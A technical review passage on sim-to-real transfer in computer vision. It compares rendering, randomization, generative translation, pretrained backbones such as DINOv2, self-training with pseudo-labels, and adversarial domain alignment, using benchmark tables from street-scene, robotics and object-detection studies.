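Human labels can also be imprecise. Broda and colleagues trained networks on renderings to find the corners of heliostats, the mirrors of solar power plants, in drone photographs. For the corners they found, the networks' average error was about 0.3 pixels on simulated images and 1 pixel on photographs. In many close-ups, the predictions looked more accurate than the hand-made labels, so annotators' errors probably account for part of the measured gap.

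Another way to get realistic renderings is to reconstruct the scene from photographs. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* reports that this has largely replaced adversarial translation in robotics. Robots trained in one such system, SplatSim, succeeded in 86.25% of attempts without real training data, compared with 97.5% for robots trained on real data.

### Comparisons under the same conditions

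Broda and colleagues varied scene settings one at a time and in every combination, always with realistic rendering. They measured average precision for detecting heliostats in photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged it over five seeds.

| Change to the training scenes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ground with random detail instead of a repeating pattern | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Dirt on the mirrors | 0.55 | 0.61 |
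| Varied lighting | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Random mirror directions | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Random positions | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Buildings, vehicles and other objects | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Random positions and other objects together | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Randomization helped greatly where it removed a pattern found only in the simulation, but it hurt where it added scenes that hardly occur in reality, such as mirrors facing one another and filling with reflections. The test set had only six photographs, showing 380 heliostats, and results varied by up to 0.07 between seeds, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) also found that some settings help more than others. For detecting industrial parts, simulating the physics of the scene contributed most, and random lighting and materials added smaller gains.

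Broda and colleagues rebuilt the six photographs in their simulator to measure the gap without differences in content. Their best network scored 0.90 on the copies and 0.63 on the originals, which is 30% lower.

In *RoboRender*, Huang, Ai and colleagues (2026) compared translation with randomization on the same simulated robot movements. They trained one policy, the network that controls the robot, on the raw renderings, one on renderings with random textures and lighting, and one on scenes repainted by a video generator. The generator received pictures of the robot arm, a text description, and the simulator's depth maps, which kept objects where the recorded movements required them to be. The table gives each policy's success rate on real robots, with ten attempts per task.

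| Training videos | All eight tasks | Four pick-and-place tasks, cluttered table | The same four, no clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw renderings | 10% | 20% | 48% |
| Random textures and lighting | 20% | 33% | 70% |
| Generated | 71% | 68% | 80% |

Translation clearly worked best, but its more realistic images were only part of the reason. The generator had also added objects to the pick-and-place scenes, and the other two training sets had no such additions. On a clear table, translation's lead over randomization shrank from 35 points to 10. Opening a fridge or drawer is better evidence for realism, because the training scenes for those tasks had no added clutter. The robot has to find a handle that looks much like the door, and it succeeded in 80% of attempts after training on generated videos and in none after training on either of the other two sets.

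The choice of generator mattered too. With videos from two general-purpose generators, the robot never opened the fridge, and it opened the drawer in at most 30% of attempts. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned their own generator on about 130,000 clips of real robots, so although the policy succeeded without real demonstrations of these tasks, it still depended on a large amount of real video.

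## Pretrained backbones and self-training

Real images can influence a network through its feature extractor as well as through a generator like that of Huang and colleagues. Engineers now rarely train a feature extractor from random weights. They usually start with a backbone already trained on a large collection of images and use synthetic images to train it for the new task.

Networks that start from ImageNet weights have already been trained on 1.2 million photographs. Much recent work on the domain gap uses DINOv2, which was pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images. Adaptation methods also seem to need pretraining. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, report that when Tang and Jia started from random weights, none of the adaptation methods they tried did better than ordinary training on the renderings.

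### What the synthetic images still have to teach

A network that starts from random weights has to learn what edges, surfaces and shapes look like from the renderings, so it learns surfaces as the renderer draws them. A good pretrained backbone already produces similar feature vectors for two photographs of buses and a different one for a photograph of a train. The synthetic images only have to teach the layers after the backbone, called the head, which part of the feature space corresponds to "bus".

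Training can also undo this advantage. Gradients from the label loss change the backbone to reduce error on game frames, but the loss doesn't measure the effect on photographs. An engineer can freeze the backbone's weights and train only the head, which leaves the features of photographs unchanged. But a frozen backbone cannot learn anything that pretraining left out, and if rendered buses have different features from real ones, the head learns the features of the rendered ones. Light fine-tuning is a compromise that keeps the original weights frozen and adds a small number of new, trainable ones.

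*Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared these choices on six backbones. Besides CLIP and DINOv2, it used EVA02, RADIO and InternVL-C. EVA02 combines CLIP features with training to fill in hidden parts of images, RADIO was trained to imitate several other foundation models, and InternVL-C is the image encoder of a vision-language model. The large versions have about 300 million weights, the giant ones 1.1 billion and InternVL-C 6 billion. The table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes after training on GTA5. For the last column, training also used unlabelled Cityscapes photographs.

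| Backbone | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned | Frozen, with added tokens | Tokens and unlabelled photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 54.8 | 56.3 | 62.4 | 72.0 |
| EVA02, large | 62.2 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 76.7 |
| DINOv2, large | 68.1 | 65.7 | 70.7 | 76.9 |
| DINOv2, giant | 69.0 | 64.6 | 71.9 | 77.0 |
| RADIO, giant | 66.3 | 69.3 | 71.9 | 78.2 |
| InternVL-C | 63.9 | – | 71.0 | 77.0 |

With no real images in the fine-tuning, the large frozen DINOv2 scored 68.1, while DeepLab-v2 trained on the same game frames scored 37.1. DINOv2 also beat the 65.1 that DeepLab-v2 scored with real labels, although its head and training recipe are newer too.

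Freezing the backbone beat full fine-tuning by 2.4 and 4.4 points for the two sizes of DINOv2, but lost by 1.5 to 4.1 points for CLIP, EVA02 and RADIO. One likely reason is that CLIP was pretrained to describe a whole image with a single vector, so it can improve more from training on segmentation.

Wei and colleagues also trained on Cityscapes labels and tested on two other sets of street photographs, BDD100K and Mapillary. Neither training set comes from the test domain, so this comparison favours the real one less than a Cityscapes test would. With full fine-tuning of the large DINOv2, training on GTA5 instead of Cityscapes lowered the score by 8.3 points on BDD100K and 9.8 on Mapillary. With the backbone frozen, the drops were 3.5 and 6.5 points. Freezing therefore seems to remove a good part of the gap for this backbone, but not all.

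### How the added tokens work

A transformer cuts an image into $n$ patches and describes each with a vector of $c$ numbers, which every layer updates. Wei and colleagues leave the layers $L_i$ frozen and add a correction between them:

$$f_{i+1} = L_{i+1}(f_i + \Delta f_i),$$

where $f_i$ holds the vectors after layer $i$. The correction depends on a set of $m = 100$ trainable vectors per layer, the tokens $T_i$. The first step compares every patch with every token:

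$$S_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_i\, T_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{c}}\right).$$

Each patch gets 100 shares that add up to 1, with the largest shares going to the tokens it resembles most. The second step mixes the tokens in these proportions, after a trainable linear map with weights $W$ and $b$:

$$\Delta \bar f_i = S_i\,(T_i W + b).$$

This step leaves out the first token. If a patch on a bus has shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the first, second and third tokens, this part of its correction is 0.7 times the second vector plus 0.1 times the third. A patch that needs no change can have nearly all its share on the first token, so this part is almost zero. A small network then turns the sum $\Delta \bar f_i + f_i$ into the correction $\Delta f_i$. Patches on a bus and patches on the road resemble different tokens, so they get different corrections.

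To save weights, all layers share the small networks, and each set of tokens is the product of two thin matrices. For the large DINOv2, with $c = 1{,}024$, a full set of tokens would have 102,400 numbers, while a 100 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 1,024 matrix have 17,984 in total. The whole addition has 2.99 million trainable weights, about 1% of the backbone.

Wei and colleagues attribute the gain partly to reduced overfitting. The loss on GTA5 fell from the frozen backbone to tokens, and again with full fine-tuning, but the score on photographs was highest with tokens. Other light methods barely improved on freezing. LoRA, which adds a small trainable matrix to the frozen weights, scored 67.3, and training only the network's additive constants scored 69.0.

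The rise from 68.1 to 70.7 probably overstates how much the tokens help. It came from thin matrices with an inner size of 16, which scored best on Cityscapes, where the other four sizes scored 68.9 to 69.5. On BDD100K, 16 scored worst. Averaged over Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary, the five sizes scored between 66.8 and 67.5, against 65.6 for the frozen backbone, so the tokens add one to two points.

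### Other backbones, and the weaker results from SYNTHIA

Schwonberg and Gottschalk collected published scores of methods that train on synthetic street scenes without target images. The table shows the highest Cityscapes score they list for each backbone. MiT-B5 is the encoder of the SegFormer network.

| Backbone | Pretraining | Trained on GTA5 | Trained on SYNTHIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 48.8 | 45.0 |
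| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 55.7 | 49.1 |
| MiT-B5 | ImageNet | 62.0 | 59.8 |
| EVA02, large | EVA02-CLIP | 70.2 | 58.0 |
| DINOv2, large | DINOv2 | 71.8 | 50.0 |

For models trained on GTA5, the choice of backbone matters more than the choice of method. New methods for ResNet-101 gained less than a point on average between early 2023 and the October 2025 survey, while switching to DINOv2 added 23 points.

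The ranking changes with SYNTHIA. DINOv2 loses 22 points and scores only 5 above ResNet-101 with ImageNet weights. DIDEX, which uses a diffusion model to make the synthetic images photorealistic and then adapts the network to them, scores highest. DINOv2's score drops even though SYNTHIA scores leave out truck and train, which should make the task easier. Schwonberg and Gottschalk suggest that SYNTHIA's unusual camera positions and poorer rendering contribute, along with its smaller size. A backbone that encodes photographs well cannot correct a head trained on unrepresentative scenes. However, only two of the listed methods used DINOv2 with SYNTHIA, so the methods themselves may explain part of the shortfall.

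Better synthetic scenes can greatly raise a frozen backbone's score on Cityscapes. When Wei and colleagues trained on GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn together, the large frozen DINOv2 rose from 68.1 to 77.0. The giant version with tokens reached 79.0, compared with 78.2 for RADIO trained on GTA5 and unlabelled Cityscapes photographs. But the frozen backbone's score on BDD100K fell from 60.0 to 59.5. UrbanSyn's images closely resemble Cityscapes, so much of the gain probably comes from a better match in content.

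Scores for models trained only on GTA5 have changed little since 2025. SoMA, which the survey lists as SoRA, reached the 71.8 in the table. It splits each weight matrix into stronger and weaker components and trains only the weaker ones, because the stronger ones seem to hold general knowledge. *GIFT* (2026), published in October, still ranks SoMA first on Cityscapes with 71.82. GIFT's own method scores 68.60 there but narrowly leads on BDD100K. Neither Rein++ nor the survey tests DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025 as the successor to DINOv2, so a newer backbone may already do better.

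An engineer with a different target and no labelled photographs cannot rank backbones this way. Diniz and colleagues propose a score that needs no target labels. They compute the average feature vector of each class from the labelled source images. For each target image, they measure the distance $d_1$ to the nearest class average and the distance $d_2$ to the second nearest, and average

$$\frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_2}$$

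over all target images. A photograph at distance 0.2 from the buses and 0.5 from the trains scores 0.6. One at 0.45 and 0.5 scores 0.1, because the backbone hardly separates the two classes for it. The score correlated strongly with accuracy after adaptation on four benchmarks, none of which contained rendered images. It assumes that the nearest class is the right one, so a backbone that places real trucks among the synthetic buses would also score well.

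### Self-training, step by step

Unlabelled photographs can improve even a strong backbone, as the last column of the Rein++ table shows. The usual method today is self-training, in which a network learns from its own predictions on the photographs:

1. Train the network, called the student, on the labelled synthetic images.
2. Copy it to make a teacher. After every training step, move the teacher's weights $\bar\theta$ slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$:

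$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta.$$

3. Give the teacher a photograph and keep its confident predictions as pseudo-labels. With a threshold of 0.8, a detector's box counts if the teacher gives its class 90%, and drops out at 60%.
4. Give the student a heavily altered version of the same photograph, for example blurred or with changed colours, and train it to predict the pseudo-labels.
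5. For segmentation, also cut all the pixels of some classes out of a synthetic image and paste them onto a photograph. The pasted pixels keep their true labels, and the rest get pseudo-labels. Train the student on this mixed image.
6. Add these losses to the ordinary loss on synthetic images, update the student, and return to step 2.

With $\alpha = 0.999$, the teacher is roughly an average of the student over the last 1,000 steps, so it changes slowly and makes steadier predictions. It also gets an easier version of the photograph than the student does, so the student can often learn from its predictions. If the student improves, the teacher does too, and more of the teacher's predictions pass the threshold. The threshold removes the teacher's uncertain predictions but keeps its confident mistakes.

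DACS introduced this kind of cross-domain mixing for street scenes in 2021, and DAFormer, by Hoyer and colleagues, combined it with a transformer backbone. DAFormer also samples synthetic images with rare classes more often, because a teacher trained on few examples of a class, such as trains, will rarely label it. It also penalises features that move away from those of the original ImageNet network, an early way of preserving what the network learned in pretraining. HRDA then added high-resolution crops for small objects. MIC hides parts of the photograph from the student, which has to infer them from the surroundings.

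DAFormer scored 68.3 on Cityscapes, HRDA 73.8 and MIC 75.9, compared with 42.4 for the adversarial method of Tsai and colleagues. The comparison exaggerates the advantage of self-training, because the backbone had improved too. Trained without target photographs, DAFormer's network scores 52.3 and HRDA's 57.4, according to Wei and colleagues. The unlabelled photographs and self-training therefore added about 16 points to each. With foundation models they add 5 to 10, and the giant DINOv2 and InternVL-C gain the least over tokens alone.

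The last column of the Rein++ table comes from a version of this recipe that trains only the tokens and the head. This version also uses SAM, a model that outlines objects without naming them, to sharpen the edges of the pseudo-labels. With the large DINOv2, the score fell from 76.9 to 71.5 when Wei and colleagues trained the whole backbone, to 71.6 without mixed images, to 71.8 without SAM and to 74.4 without hiding parts of photographs.

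Once unlabelled photographs are available, the foundation model's advantage on this benchmark nearly disappears. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 76.8, against 76.9 for the large DINOv2 and 78.2 for RADIO. DINOv2 does especially badly on sidewalks, scoring 63.4 against MIC's 80.1. It scored 61.9 there before adaptation, so the photographs hardly helped. A teacher that confidently labels sidewalk as road would produce this result, although Wei and colleagues do not test that explanation. RADIO scored 77.3 on sidewalks, so the weakness does not affect every backbone.

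### DINO Teacher: labels from a larger network

How well self-training works depends on the model it starts from. Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025), in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, adapted object detectors from Cityscapes to the daytime photographs of BDD100K. Using a teacher averaged from the student raised the score from 29.1 to only 30.1 with VGG16, a small, older backbone, but from 37.9 to 42.7 with a ResNet-50. With FCOS, another type of detector, the score collapsed as soon as training on pseudo-labels began, at every threshold they tried from 0.3 to 0.8.

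DINO Teacher separates the teacher from the student. It trains a detection head on a frozen giant DINOv2 using the labelled source images, and the resulting model labels all the target photographs once, before the student's training begins. The student can therefore stay small enough to run in a car or a robot. The large labeller scores 51.1 on BDD100K without any training on that dataset, and the VGG16 student that learns from its labels reaches 47.8. Training the student on BDD100K's own labels gives 54.4.

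The student can also score higher than its teacher. A smaller DINOv2 teacher scored 42.7, and its student scored 46.0. The student trains on the true labels of the source images and only the confident labels from the teacher.

DINO Teacher also has an alignment loss that pulls the student's features for each image patch, source or target, towards those that a frozen DINOv2 computes for the same patch. Because the loss never compares source images with target images, it cannot move the features of target trucks onto those of source buses, as losses that match whole distributions can. If DINOv2 gives buses similar features in both domains, the student learns to do so too.

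The BDD100K experiment uses photographs for both domains. With a synthetic source, DINO Teacher would need a labeller trained on renderings, and the scores for frozen backbones in Rein++ suggest that this would work reasonably well.

### Whether adversarial alignment still adds anything

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked in *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* whether adaptation is still useful with a modern backbone. They tested this on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects shown in photographs, product pictures, art and clip art. A ConvNeXt-XL pretrained on 14 million ImageNet images reached an average accuracy of 83.5% after training on photographs alone. The best adapted ResNet-50 in their comparison reached 72.8%, even though it had images from the target domain.

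They then added adaptation to the strong backbones. The table gives ConvNeXt-XL's accuracy on four collections. The target images are pictures in other styles, except in the camera-trap collection, where they are photographs of wild animals from new locations. MCC, the most recent method in the table, trains the network to confuse classes less on target images.

| Training | Office-Home | Birds, paintings | Camera traps | DomainNet |
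|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 83.5 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 45.3 |
| Domain-adversarial (DANN) | 86.7 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 48.8 |
| Class-conditional adversarial (CDAN) | 89.5 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 51.2 |
| MCC | 88.9 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 45.6 |

Adversarial alignment still added 3 to 12 points on the three datasets whose domains differ in style. Plain adversarial training lost 15 points on the camera traps, probably because cameras in different places record different mixtures of species, so the class proportions differ. The ranking of methods also depended on the backbone, since MCC beats CDAN on ResNets but not in these tests. Kim and colleagues write that every method hurt accuracy on Office-Home's clip art, but this looks like a mistake, because the unadapted scores for art and clip art are swapped between two of their tables.

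Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combine alignment with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two altered versions of an image similar features and different images different ones. They train a feature extractor with both methods on unlabelled images from the two domains, using a gradient reversal layer and a domain classifier for alignment. They then freeze the extractor and train a predictor on the labelled source images.

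Starting from random weights, Jiao and colleagues' ResNet was the best of its group on four of six transfers between the Office collections. The scores were very low, though. From Amazon pictures to webcam images, it reached 16.7%, against 10.1% for ordinary training. On Office-Home it did worse than ordinary training on all six transfers. With pretrained weights, a plain vision transformer beat their method on all 18 single-source transfers and reached 95.0% on the Amazon-to-webcam task. Pretraining therefore added about 80 points on that task, while the new loss function raised accuracy by a few points without pretraining and lowered it by a few with it. They do not test the contrastive and adversarial parts separately, so the drop in accuracy with pretrained weights may not come from the alignment. Plain adversarial training did help in their experiments, raising a pretrained ResNet's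 accuracy on DomainNet by 6 to 14 points.

With DINO Teacher, Lavoie and colleagues gained far more from better pseudo-labels than from either kind of alignment. On BDD100K, the averaged teacher alone scored 30.1. Adding adversarial alignment raised the score to 31.8, and aligning to DINOv2 instead raised it to 35.3. Using DINOv2's labels with adversarial alignment gave 46.8, and using DINOv2 for both labels and alignment gave 47.8.

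None of these comparisons used a rendered source, so they don't show how much alignment would add to a model that uses a frozen DINOv2 backbone and is trained on GTA5. They do make it unlikely that strong backbones work well because they remove information about an image's origin. For instance, the domain classifier of Odunlami and colleagues worked almost perfectly on features from the pretrained V-JEPA. Kim and colleagues plotted features of photographs and clip art and found that the two overlapped much more in stronger backbones, even before adaptation. These findings are compatible, because features can place a bus near other buses from either domain and still contain some information about the image's origin.

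### Whether the pretraining data already covered the target

The label "without real images" on a score applies only to fine-tuning. If the backbone learned from the test photographs, or from many like them, during pretraining, the score would be weak evidence of how well synthetic training transfers to a new place.

DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, most of them found by searching a huge web collection for pictures similar to those in existing research datasets. Searching with the Cityscapes training photographs contributed about a million images. The training set excludes near-copies of the test and validation images of the benchmarks used, so DINOv2 probably did not learn from the 500 Cityscapes validation photographs, but it did learn from many pictures chosen because they looked like Cityscapes.

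This is an advantage for an engineer who needs a working system, much like the retrieved photographs that beat generated images in the study by Geng and colleagues, but it weakens the results as a test of synthetic data. Schwonberg and Gottschalk's objection to borrowing styles from ImageNet applies at least as strongly to a backbone like this one. The scores may also not carry over to X-rays or industrial parts, which are much rarer on the web than streets. A fairer test would use photographs taken after the pretraining images were collected, or ones that were never online.

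Familiarity with such pictures is clearly not enough by itself, since DINOv2 did far worse on Cityscapes when its labelled images came from SYNTHIA.
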